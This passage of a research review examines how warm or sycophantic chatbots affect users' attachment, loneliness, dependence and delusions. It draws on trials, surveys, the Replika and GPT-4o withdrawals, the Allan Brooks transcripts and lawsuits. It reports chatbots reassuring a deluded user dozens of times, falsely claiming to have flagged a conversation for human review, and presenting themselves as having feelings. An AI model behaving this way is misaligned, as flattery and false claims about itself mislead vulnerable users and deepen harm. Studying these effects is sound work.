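where λ works like a dial. Suppose one number in a is 2.0 and the matching number in v is 0.6. With λ = 0.5 the model continues with 2.3, with λ = −1 it continues with 1.4, and with λ = 0 nothing changes. The trial used five settings (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1), and each participant kept the same one, chosen at random, for the whole month.

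Instructing the model to be friendly would have been simpler, but users can override an instruction. In simulated conversations, a request to change style moved instructed models by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, and the steered model by less than a quarter of a point.

Turning the dial from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used, also raised the model's score on sycophancy tests from 37% to 89%. The trial therefore measures the combined effect of warmth and agreement.

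Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either their own emotional lives or British politics, and gave half of them a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one session with the chatbot and, about a month later, answered further questions.

### Fading appeal and growing sadness

The table compares the warm models (settings above zero) with the cold ones (settings below zero), averaged over the month except for the last row, which comes from the end of the trial. All the ratings are on scales from 0 to 100:

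| Rating | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Relying on it | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderate warmth setting, around 0.5, and people reacted against the warmest model. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the typical model released in 2025 behaved like one set to about 0.3, fairly close to that peak.

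The appeal of warmth also wore off. In the first session, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session while those of the cold models rose by 0.19, so about half of the change came from people tiring of warmth and the rest from people growing to like the cold models more. Preference training, which usually relies on judgements of single interactions, will therefore tend to overrate warmth.

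The feeling of being understood also fell, by 1.7 points a week on average and faster with warmer models. This gives some support to Heyselaar's suggestion that people stop responding socially to a technology as they get used to it, although people still felt better understood by the warm models.

Sadness at the end of the week's conversations, by contrast, rose by 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with warmer models. Kirk and colleagues treat this as a sign of wanting, but most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. If repeated rewards were building up a desire, one would expect it to grow from the start, so the late jump looks more like ordinary regret that something is ending.

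Kirk and colleagues also wanted a measure that did not rely on self-report. After all the other tasks, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the chatbot, which would take a little of their own time. About 44% did so, some of them probably just out of politeness. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session, but people with warm models were not significantly more likely to do it than people with cold ones.

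### Wanting more while liking less

Averages can hide people who move in different directions, so Kirk and colleagues estimated a trend in liking and a trend in wanting for each participant. Liking combined the ratings of how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, and wanting was the weekly rating of sadness. Participants divided as follows:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
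| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The trial's most striking result is the 23.0% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues describe this pattern as a signal of dependency forming. It falls far short of clinical addiction, which requires features such as loss of control and harm to the person's life.

The figure is less alarming than it sounds. The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so a person whose liking fell very slightly counts the same as one who came to dislike the chatbot. Some people will also fall into each category by chance. Wanting rose for 68.2% of participants and liking fell for 41.1%, so if the two trends were unrelated, about 28% of people would show both. The actual figure was lower, so liking and wanting tended to move together.

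The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence that the chatbot's manner made a difference. Kirk and colleagues express it as a number needed to harm, the number of people who must be exposed to something for one more of them to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with exposure − risk without it)

The number was 23 for warm models compared with cold ones, and also 23 for emotional conversations compared with political ones. It was 11 for people who had both a warm model and emotional conversations, compared with people who had neither. These numbers and the reported odds ratios imply that about 25% of people with warm models showed the pattern of wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, compared with 21% of those with cold models. The rates were about 27% for people who had the combination and 18% for people who had neither. So most of the people who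 showed the pattern with a warm chatbot would probably have shown it with a cold one. The result for warmth alone is borderline (p = 0.025 in a test that looked only for an increase). The result for the combination, which companion apps usually offer, is stronger (p = 0.002).

### Better moods, but no better health

People with warm models felt slightly better immediately after a conversation than people with cold ones, by 2.5 points out of 100. That benefit shrank over the month.

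Before and after the trial, participants also completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Warm models had no detectable effect on either. The estimates rule out an average benefit or harm of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation over four weeks, compared with a cold chatbot.

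People who talked about their emotional lives ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Comparison with the single-session group suggests that the emotional conversations did no harm. After a month, people who discussed their emotions were about the same as people who had talked to the chatbot once, while those who discussed politics were 0.09 standard deviations better. This comparison is weaker evidence because Kirk and colleagues recruited the month-long and single-session groups from the same pool but did not assign people to them at random. It is also unclear why discussing politics with a chatbot would improve emotional health.

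### Imagined memory and belief in consciousness

Half of the participants used a chatbot with no memory of earlier conversations. Within this half, those who had a warm model rated it 13 points more personalised than those who had a cold one. This is an unusually clear case of the Eliza effect, because friendliness alone made people credit the program with knowing them.

The warm models also moved people's view of the chatbot 14 points from "tool" towards "friend", one of the largest effects of warmth in the trial, though most people still saw it as more of a tool. This view had formed by the end of the first week and then stayed about the same.

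At the end of the month, Kirk and colleagues asked participants about AI assistants in general. People who had talked to warm models rated AI 11 points higher on how conscious it seems. They also scored 4.9 points higher on questions about whether AI really is conscious, has emotions, is self-aware and can feel pleasure or pain. The second effect is more interesting because anyone might say that a chatty program seems conscious without believing that it is. Most participants still did not believe that AI is conscious. Among people who had a single session, the warm models had no significant effect on this belief a month later.

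Earlier surveys found that people who used ChatGPT more often were more likely to think it was conscious, but could not show whether the use or the belief came first. The trial shows that a month of talking to a chatbot that claims to have feelings and experiences can shift this belief. That isn't very surprising, because the chatbot was in effect telling users false things about itself every weekday. The trial does not show whether the belief would fade after a few months without the chatbot, or whether using a cold chatbot also changes it.

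### Attachment without evidence of conditioning

None of this shows that the chatbot conditioned its users. Kirk and colleagues fixed the number of sessions and paid people £12 an hour to attend, with bonuses for completing each week. Participants could not use the chatbot more if they found it rewarding, so the trial could not detect whether the chatbot reinforced use.

The warmth also did not depend on what the user did. A participant with a setting of 0.5 kept it whether they confided in the chatbot or typed one-word answers. In this respect the participants were like the pigeons that received food at matched times whatever they were doing. The trial shows that a month of exposure to warmth increases people's attachment and their stated intention to seek AI companionship, but they may not act on that intention.

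A different version of the trial could test for reinforcement. After two weeks of assigned sessions, participants could open the chatbot whenever they liked, without pay. If people with warm models opened it more often and kept opening it after it stopped answering warmly, this would be good evidence of conditioning.

### Voice and text in the trial by MIT and OpenAI

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another four-week trial. A team from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, but let them choose how much more to use it. The team randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice. They also gave some people a personal topic each day, gave others an impersonal one, and let the rest talk about whatever they liked.

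These assignments affected how long people used ChatGPT. They averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging voice. People who could choose their own topics averaged 6.0 minutes a day, about a minute more than those who were assigned one. Some of the difference between voice and text may be because listening to an answer usually takes longer than reading it.

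Average use hardly changed over the four weeks. If ChatGPT had been conditioning the typical participant to use it more, use would probably have risen. The five-minute task could have hidden a small increase, but most people did little more than they had to.

For the same amount of use, people in both voice groups ended the month slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT than people in the text group, and showed fewer signs of compulsive use. This seems to contradict the idea that a more human-like chatbot creates more attachment, but text was warmer in some ways. About 47% of ChatGPT's written messages expressed empathy, compared with 43% in the engaging voice and 29% in the neutral one. Participants also disclosed more in text, perhaps because typing is more private than talking.

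Comparing people at the same amount of use is also a problem, because the voices themselves increased use. Someone who spent six minutes a day with text was keener than most text users, while someone who spent six minutes with the engaging voice was about average. Matching them by minutes therefore undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. The small advantage of voice may be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than a direct comparison of the groups would provide.

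People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent and with fewer signs of compulsive use. All these differences were small, and there was little dependence to reduce. After the first week, emotional dependence averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Across all groups, people were less lonely at the end of the study than at the beginning, but they also socialised less. Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

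### What goes with heavy use

In this trial's best-known finding, people who used ChatGPT more ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after Fang and colleagues accounted for their starting levels. Nobody assigned people to heavy use, so this is a correlation. For example, a participant whose closest friend moved away in the second week might become lonelier and therefore talk to ChatGPT more.

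People who felt ChatGPT shared their emotions were also more dependent on it at the end of the month. Those who thought it recognised and cared about their negative feelings socialised slightly more with other people. Fang and colleagues measured these beliefs only at that point, and present the associations as ideas for further research.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) report on the same trial and also analyse ordinary ChatGPT use. They say 2,539 people entered the trial, so fewer than two in five finished it. Those who stayed may have enjoyed ChatGPT more, or needed the $100 payment more, than those who left. Among those who finished, signs of dependence grew most in the small group who used ChatGPT most. People in that group were most often given the engaging voice and a free choice of topic. Because Fang and colleagues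 assigned both at random, this suggests that design can help to produce heavy use.

To study ordinary use, Phang and colleagues used language models to search more than three million conversations for signs of emotion, such as affection, pet names or requests for support. They concentrated on about 6,000 people who were among the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode on at least one day. Even in this group, most people showed most of these signs rarely or never. A small number showed them in more than half of their conversations.

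The researchers followed these users for up to three months. The share of emotional conversations stayed level or fell for most of them, but rose for a small group. This is decent evidence against the idea that ChatGPT gradually draws the typical heavy user into an emotional relationship. The result is less reassuring about the small group, because the logs do not show whether ChatGPT or something else in their lives caused the increase.

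### Relief over a week and loneliness over a year

Some experiments have found that chatbots make people less lonely. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2026) found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to an AI assistant built for tasks. Loneliness also fell over a week of use. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, notes that the other person was a stranger. This is a low standard because lonely people usually lack someone who knows them.

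The review also describes an experiment in which texting every day with a randomly chosen peer reduced loneliness more than texting with an AI companion. The peers had met briefly in person, which may have helped. In a six-week study, students who received a companion app designed for wellbeing did better emotionally than those who did not. That result may not apply to apps designed mainly to keep people using them.

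Over longer periods the findings are less favourable. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times in a year. Repeated surveys can show which change came first, but the answer depended on how they measured loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots tended to be lonelier later. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but more chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected.

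In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn calls it intuitive that loneliness leads people to chatbots, and says that turning to AI can "potentially exacerbate" loneliness. The evidence for the second claim is weaker because it rests on one question. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* quotes the researchers' warning against drawing strong conclusions from exploratory analyses. Not every kind of loneliness sends people to a chatbot, either. The same article reports that a breakup tended to leave people feeling less connected four months later but did not lead them to use chatbots more.

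A person may feel better after every conversation and still be as lonely at the end of the year, just as the mood benefits in Kirk and colleagues' trial had no detectable effect on people's health. It would be more worrying if the relief led people to put off seeing friends. To test that, researchers would need to give some lonely people an AI companion for several months, give others none, and record how often both groups saw other people.

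*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2026) looks instead at what users of companion chatbots write on social media. It found more expressions of grief and more attention to relationships, but also more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. People who write more about being lonely may have become lonelier or more willing to talk about it.

### Companion users who disclose more

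*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 Americans who already used Character.AI, a companion app where people talk to fictional characters, invented partners and many other personas. Only 12% said companionship was their main reason for using it, but 51% described their relationship with a chatbot in words like "friend" or "partner". *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026.

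People who used Character.AI mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing than other users. Zhang and colleagues found this whether they relied on people's stated reasons for using the app, their descriptions of the relationship or the conversations that 237 participants shared. But in the full survey, people who used the app more intensively reported higher wellbeing. The intensity scale included questions about emotional connection to the chatbots, so it may have measured enthusiasm as well as time spent.

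The result about self-disclosure attracted the most attention. Among people who gave companionship as their main reason for using the chatbot, those more willing to disclose personal matters had lower wellbeing. This link was statistically significant only for that measure of companionship. When Zhang and colleagues used people's descriptions of the relationship instead, the link was weaker and could have been due to chance.

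Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) makes a stronger claim than a single survey can support. The survey can show that companion users who disclose a lot are worse off on average, which helps a company or a doctor know whom to look out for, but it can't show that disclosure made them worse off. Their distress may instead have come first and led them to the chatbot. Among the conversations with the most disclosure, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts, and people in that state have more painful things to disclose.

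The survey also casts some doubt on the hope that chatbots make up for a lack of friends. People with few close friends and relatives were more likely to use Character.AI for companionship, but those who did were no closer in wellbeing to people with many friends than those who didn't. If chatbots were a good substitute for friends, one might expect them to narrow that gap, but the people who turned to them may have been the most isolated to begin with.

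Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 people for *Living with AI Companions*, and 439 of them returned for a second survey a year later. About a quarter of the 439 had stopped using chatbots. People who had used Character.AI intensively were more likely to have continued, but those who had used it for companionship or disclosed more were not. This may mean that routine keeps people coming back more than intimacy does.

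How intensively people used the app at the start had no significant direct link with their wellbeing a year later, but the team found an indirect one. People who used the app more at the start also used it more a year later, and heavier users at that point spent less time with others in person and had lower wellbeing. However, the team measured later use, time with others and later wellbeing in the same survey, so the pattern could also arise if people who become depressed go out less and chat more.

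### The studies compared

The experiments last six weeks at most, while the studies that cover a year are surveys:

| Study | Design | Duration | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Random assignment to warmer or colder models | 4 weeks | Liking, attachment, health, beliefs | Warmth raised attachment and belief in AI consciousness but not health; its appeal faded |
| Fang and colleagues | Random assignment to text or voice, and to topics | 4 weeks | Loneliness, dependence, socialising | Small differences between groups; heavy use went with worse outcomes |
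| Phang and colleagues | Analysis of ChatGPT conversations | Up to 3 months | Signs of emotion | Level or falling for most heavy users, rising for a few |
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | Experiments | One session to a week | Loneliness | Fell |
| Wellbeing app, described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* | Comparison with students not given the app | 6 weeks | Wellbeing | Improved |
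| Folk and Dunn | Four surveys | 12 months | Loneliness, social connection | More use predicted loneliness on one measure of two |
| Zhang and colleagues, first study | One survey and shared conversations | None | Wellbeing | Lower among companion users |
| Zhang and colleagues, follow-up | Two surveys | About 12 months | Wellbeing | No direct link with earlier use; lower among people still using chatbots heavily |

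## Dependence, withdrawal and delusion

Trials with ordinary volunteers are unlikely to include many people whose chatbot use has gone badly wrong. About a quarter of the participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, but that falls far short of addiction. Evidence about the worst cases comes mostly from users' posts in online forums, their reactions when a company suddenly changed its chatbot, transcripts of very long conversations, lawsuits and companies' own counts.

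### Six components of addiction

Psychologists who think people can become addicted to an activity, and not only to a drug, often look for six components that the psychologist Mark Griffiths set out in 2005. Karen Shen and colleagues applied them to chatbots in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*. They searched 14 Reddit forums for posts and comments in which people described their own chatbot use as addictive. They analysed 334 of these, and 197 mentioned symptoms:

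| Component | Meaning | Posts that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | The activity dominates the person's thoughts and behaviour | 109 (55%) |
| Conflict | It interferes with other parts of life | 63 (32%) |
| Relapse | The person tries to cut down and fails | 45 (23%) |
| Withdrawal | The person feels bad when unable to do it | 38 (19%) |
| Mood modification | The activity changes how the person feels | 28 (14%) |
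| Tolerance | The person needs more of it for the same effect | Not found in the usual sense |

The people who wrote these posts already thought they had a problem, so the percentages can't show how common the symptoms are among chatbot users in general. The posts are more useful as descriptions of the symptoms. One person kept deleting and reinstalling the app, no longer enjoyed anything else, and found that only the chatbot relieved their stress.

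The missing component, tolerance, is a problem for the comparison with drugs. Shen and colleagues found that people more often started extra conversations or used chatbots for new purposes than spent increasing amounts of time on them, and suggest that this broadening is a form of tolerance. That stretches the definition a long way, because someone who learns that a spreadsheet program can draw charts will also use it for more purposes.

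The researchers classified 125 posts as role play, in which people became absorbed in stories and fictional worlds, 86 as companionship and 13 as compulsive searching for information, so most of the posts they could classify were not about a relationship with a chatbot. Dependence also did not require a false belief. In the researchers' paraphrase, one user wrote, "The hardest part is knowing it isn't real". Three others relied on a chatbot because they could not hurt it, which is close to the opposite of the Eliza effect.

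Shen and colleagues attribute the appeal of chatbots to what they call the AI Genie phenomenon, in which people get exactly what they want with very little effort. Because nearly every request is rewarded, the habit should fade fairly quickly once the rewards stop, a process called extinction. But deleting the app doesn't lead to extinction, because the conversations are just as rewarding when the person reinstalls it. This may be why simply trying to break the habit had mixed results, with 13 posts calling it helpful and 15 unhelpful. Replacing the chatbot with a hobby or a similar activity, such as writing stories, helped in 18 of 19 cases, though people who succeed may be more inclined to post about it.

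### The case against calling it addiction

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, warn against treating intensive or habitual use as an addiction. They point out that new technologies have often caused moral panics, and that researchers had already adapted the criteria for drug and alcohol problems into at least four scales of ChatGPT addiction. They would accept the label only with convincing evidence of harmful consequences, impaired control, distress and difficulty in functioning, and they found no robust evidence of these.

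The worry about dependence scales seems justified. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 1,000 users in which 76% showed light to moderate dependence. With a share that high, the questionnaire was probably measuring ordinary reliance, which most people also have on their phones or cars.

*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* argues that chatbots share several features with established behavioural addictions, including constant availability, rapid personal feedback and little social risk. These features make addiction plausible, but search engines have most of them too.

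Many of the posts that Shen and colleagues collected describe impaired control and harm to the writer's work or studies, which partly answers the critics. The posts are decent evidence that some people have a serious problem, but they can't show that it is a new disorder rather than, say, depression or loneliness expressed through chatbot use. In 22 of the role-play posts, people mentioned compulsive daydreaming, and for at least one of them it had begun long before they used a chatbot.

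The World Health Organization recognises gaming disorder when a person loses control over gaming, gives it priority over other activities and continues despite harm, usually for at least a year. To diagnose dependence on chatbots, clinicians could interview a random sample of users using similar criteria and follow them over time. This would also show how common dependence is, which can't be determined from forum posts or questionnaires given to volunteers.

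Reports of this research often leave out these limits. The OECD's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Causing Addiction-Like Harm Among U.S. Teens* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, states that companion chatbots have "led to psychological harm". The underlying study, *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), analysed what self-described 13- to 17-year-olds wrote on a Reddit forum about Character.AI.

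### Replika without erotic role play

When a company changes a chatbot for everyone overnight, it creates a natural experiment. Users did not choose the change, so a sudden shift in what they write is unlikely to come from events in their own lives.

In February 2023 Luka, the company behind Replika, removed erotic role play from the app. According to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), Luka gave no warning, and users on a Reddit forum with 60,000 members described their companions as "lobotomized", with some reporting suicidal thoughts. Luka restored the feature in March for people who had joined before the change.

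These reactions could be extinction, grief or annoyance at losing a useful product, and each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | What users should do after the change |
|---|---|
| Extinction | Keep trying what used to work, perhaps harder at first, then gradually stop |
| Grief | Miss one particular companion and reject an equally capable substitute |
| Loss of a product | Complain about missing functions and settle for any good replacement |

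The evidence for grief is the strongest. In a survey reported in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), 120 people rated how much they would mourn losing Replika and six other things. Replika averaged 64 out of 100, below a pet at 75 but well above a favourite brand at 47. The gap between Replika and the brand was smaller for disappointment (75 against 64), so people seem to have expected to feel more than a customer's dissatisfaction. But they were only imagining the loss, and how often they used something predicted their mourning more strongly than what kind of thing it was.

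*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of people whose AI companions had changed or disappeared. Some users described the change as a death or even a murder. Others saved their old conversations and tried to recreate the companion on another service. Users did the same in *After the lights go out*, a study of posts on the Chinese network Weibo about the shutdown of an AI agent. This effort suggests that they wanted that particular companion, not just a good chatbot.

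None of this is a medical finding. Alcívar Ponce and colleagues note that reports of withdrawal and anxiety came largely from what people wrote online, not from clinical diagnoses. Some users reacted by avoiding all chatbots, the opposite of craving them, and others spent more time with people.

Forum posts also can't establish extinction, because they record what people wrote about the change, not how often they tried the old behaviour. Some users tried to get around the new restrictions, which fits extinction because animals often respond harder just after a reward stops. But a grieving user or an annoyed customer might do the same. Luka could have settled the question by counting how many romantic messages each user sent per day before and after the change.

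### The two withdrawals of GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, but the protests were so strong that it soon restored the older model for paying users, as *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts. It permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Most people had no free access to the model by then, but the figure suggests that the protesters were a small minority, even if they numbered in the hundreds of thousands.

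*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." The name, the app and possibly the stored memories were still available, so this user was attached to something more specific than the service. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning. Other complaints were about quality, and the same paper quotes an English-speaking user who found the new version worse at reasoning.

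*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) summarises research by De Freitas and colleagues on the Replika change and the launch of GPT-5. They analysed 54,861 posts and ran seven surveys with 1,452 people. After each update, people wrote more negatively, and they more often described the change as a loss and wanted the old version back.

The GPT-4o case does not separate grief from withdrawal very well, because GPT-5 had a different personality and also validated users less. To separate the two, a researcher could give some users a model with a new personality that validates them as much as before, and others a model with the old personality that validates them less. The first group should be content if users were missing the validation, and the second if they were grieving for the old personality.

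*Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* adds that distress may be an expected response to suddenly losing support, and a matter of consumer protection. This is often the simplest explanation, because a person who loses a sympathetic listener without warning has reason to be upset, and being upset is not a sign of illness.

### Allan Brooks and fifty reassurances

In May 2025, after three weeks of talking to ChatGPT, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could take down the internet. OpenAI had already withdrawn its most sycophantic update, so the withdrawal had not removed the danger.

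Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained the transcripts, which run to over a million words. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how ChatGPT told Brooks that the world's fate was in his hands and urged him to contact government agencies. Adler checked 200 of ChatGPT's messages with classifiers that OpenAI and MIT had developed to label messages automatically, and they marked more than 85% as showing unwavering agreement. Agreement is often the right response, so it is hard to tell how unusual that is without the rate in ordinary conversations.

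Brooks did have doubts. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, who include several psychiatrists, count more than fifty times when he asked for confirmation and ChatGPT assured him that the discovery was real. When he asked whether ChatGPT was just hyping him up, it answered, "Not at all."

A little probability shows why repeated reassurance is so persuasive. Someone who treats each reassurance as a separate piece of evidence should update like this:

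new odds = old odds × (chance of reassurance if true ÷ chance of reassurance if false)

Suppose a man puts the odds that his discovery is real at 1 to 1,000. He assumes that the chatbot would confirm a real discovery 90% of the time and a false one 45% of the time, so each confirmation doubles the odds. After ten confirmations the odds are about even, and after twenty they are over 1,000 to 1 in favour.

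His arithmetic is correct, but both of his assumptions are wrong. If the chatbot confirms nearly everything, it is almost as likely to confirm a false claim as a true one, so its answer is almost no evidence. The answers are also not independent, since they come from one model continuing one conversation. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein compared a similar mistake to buying several copies of the morning paper to check that a story in it is true.

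The conversation itself makes the problem worse, because a language model writes each reply as a continuation of the text so far. Once that text contains weeks of excitement about a discovery, another excited message is a likely continuation. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman tested this for the New York Times by having models from Anthropic and Google continue Brooks's conversation from partway through. Both responded much as ChatGPT had. According to Longreads, Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, thinks chatbots in long conversations can have trouble recognising that what they are saying has become absurd.

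Fortune (2025) reports that Brooks finally came out of his delusion with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini. A new conversation with Gemini gave him a more independent opinion.

Brooks's last exchanges with ChatGPT contain a clear example of the Eliza effect. He asked it to report what had happened to OpenAI, and it replied that it had flagged the conversation for human review as a serious incident. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this. When Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team himself, the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. Another distressed user, who died in April 2025, had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. Both men believed ChatGPT's false statements about what it could do.

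ChatGPT's agreement strengthened his delusion, much as a bad adviser's would. People often call this "reinforcement", but in conditioning, the reassurance would strengthen his habit of asking for it, because each answer briefly relieved his doubt. His fifty requests fit that explanation, but he may also have kept asking because he had no other way to check his mathematics, and the transcripts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

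### Other delusional conversations

Brooks was not unique. All 19 chat logs in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* contain signs of delusional thinking by the user, which the chatbot often encouraged or helped to create. But the logs came from users or relatives who had reported harm, so they can't show how often such conversations happen. They also can't show how many of these users would have developed delusions without a chatbot. *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* makes the sceptical case that readers enjoy frightening stories about technology and that therapists have a commercial reason to spread them, but accepts that sycophancy is a real problem.

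*DelusionEval* (2026) took 677 stretches of conversation from 18 people who reported delusional spirals and had current chatbots write the next reply. Models newer than GPT-4o still behaved in ways typical of such spirals. GPT-5.4 did so more often when it had more of the earlier conversation to work from, which supports the explanation based on context. A good score on this test would not prove that a model is safe, because the users' side of each conversation could not change in response to a better answer.

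### What companies have counted

Only the companies can see enough conversations to estimate how common these problems are. In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates for ChatGPT, which then had about 800 million users a week:

| Possible sign in a user's messages | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
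| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These figures describe ChatGPT's users but don't show how ChatGPT affects them. About one in twenty American adults has serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will reach many people in crisis. The figures also depend on how well OpenAI's software detects rare signs. If it wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, it would produce 400,000 false cases.

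In an Anthropic study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it could disempower users by distorting their beliefs, value judgements or actions. They counted conversations rather than people, and found severe potential to distort beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, value judgements in one in 2,100 and actions in one in 6,000. An example of severe potential to distort beliefs would be confirming a user's theory that strangers are persecuting them.

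One in 1,300 is 0.077%, which looks almost the same as OpenAI's rate for psychosis, but the two are not comparable. If such conversations fell at random, a person who had 20 conversations a week would have about a 1.5% chance of at least one:

1 − (1 − 1/1,300)²⁰ ≈ 0.015

They probably cluster among a few people, so the share of users affected would be lower. The word "potential" also matters, because the researchers usually could not see what a user did afterwards.

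The study's most worrying result is that users gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to others. Training on such ratings could make these conversations more common.

### Lawsuits and what they have settled

Lawsuits can force companies to disclose what they knew, but a complaint contains only one side's allegations. A settlement ends a case, usually without an admission of fault, and a judge who lets a case continue has only decided that the allegations would support a legal claim if true. Only a verdict or a judgment after the court has heard the evidence is a finding.

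Megan Garcia brought the first prominent case against a companion app in October 2024, when she sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the app had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship with a character and failed to protect him. The company expressed sympathy but contested the claims, arguing in part that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the case proceed. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle with her and with families in several other states. They did not disclose the terms, and no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to her son's death.

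OpenAI faces similar claims. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in August 2025. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Brooks and six others also sued that November. He therefore has a legal interest in how people interpret his transcripts, though Adler had published his analysis a month before the suit.

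The largest legal action so far began on 14 October 2026, when the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people to plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Iowa's attorney general called ChatGPT a "fake friend". The states also accuse the company of fostering emotional dependency and misleading parents (The News International, *OpenAI sued by eight states over ChatGPT youth safety*, 2026).

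OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders. It added that no system can be perfect. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. Florida had sued the company in June and British Columbia in September. The company also faced dozens of private suits.

The eight states' cases are only weeks old and so far consist of allegations. The states claim under consumer protection law that OpenAI hurt children and deceived adults (AsiaOne, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, 2026). Under such laws, a state can generally win by showing that a company misled the public about its product, without proving that the product caused a particular death. The suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT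 hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026), so OpenAI may have a strong incentive to settle too. If it does, the public may never see the internal records that would show whether anyone at the company expected agreeable answers to make people dependent.

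## What weakens the effect: disclosure, design and law

Lawsuits come after someone has been hurt, but other remedies try to prevent the harm. A notice can correct what users believe about a chatbot. A chatbot that says a plain goodbye when a user leaves puts less pressure on them to stay, and a different training target changes which replies the model learns to give. Laws can require any of these measures, but legislators in the United States have relied mostly on notices. Notices correct the belief that a chatbot is a person, but few users who are attached to a chatbot believe this.

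### Notices that the user is talking to a machine

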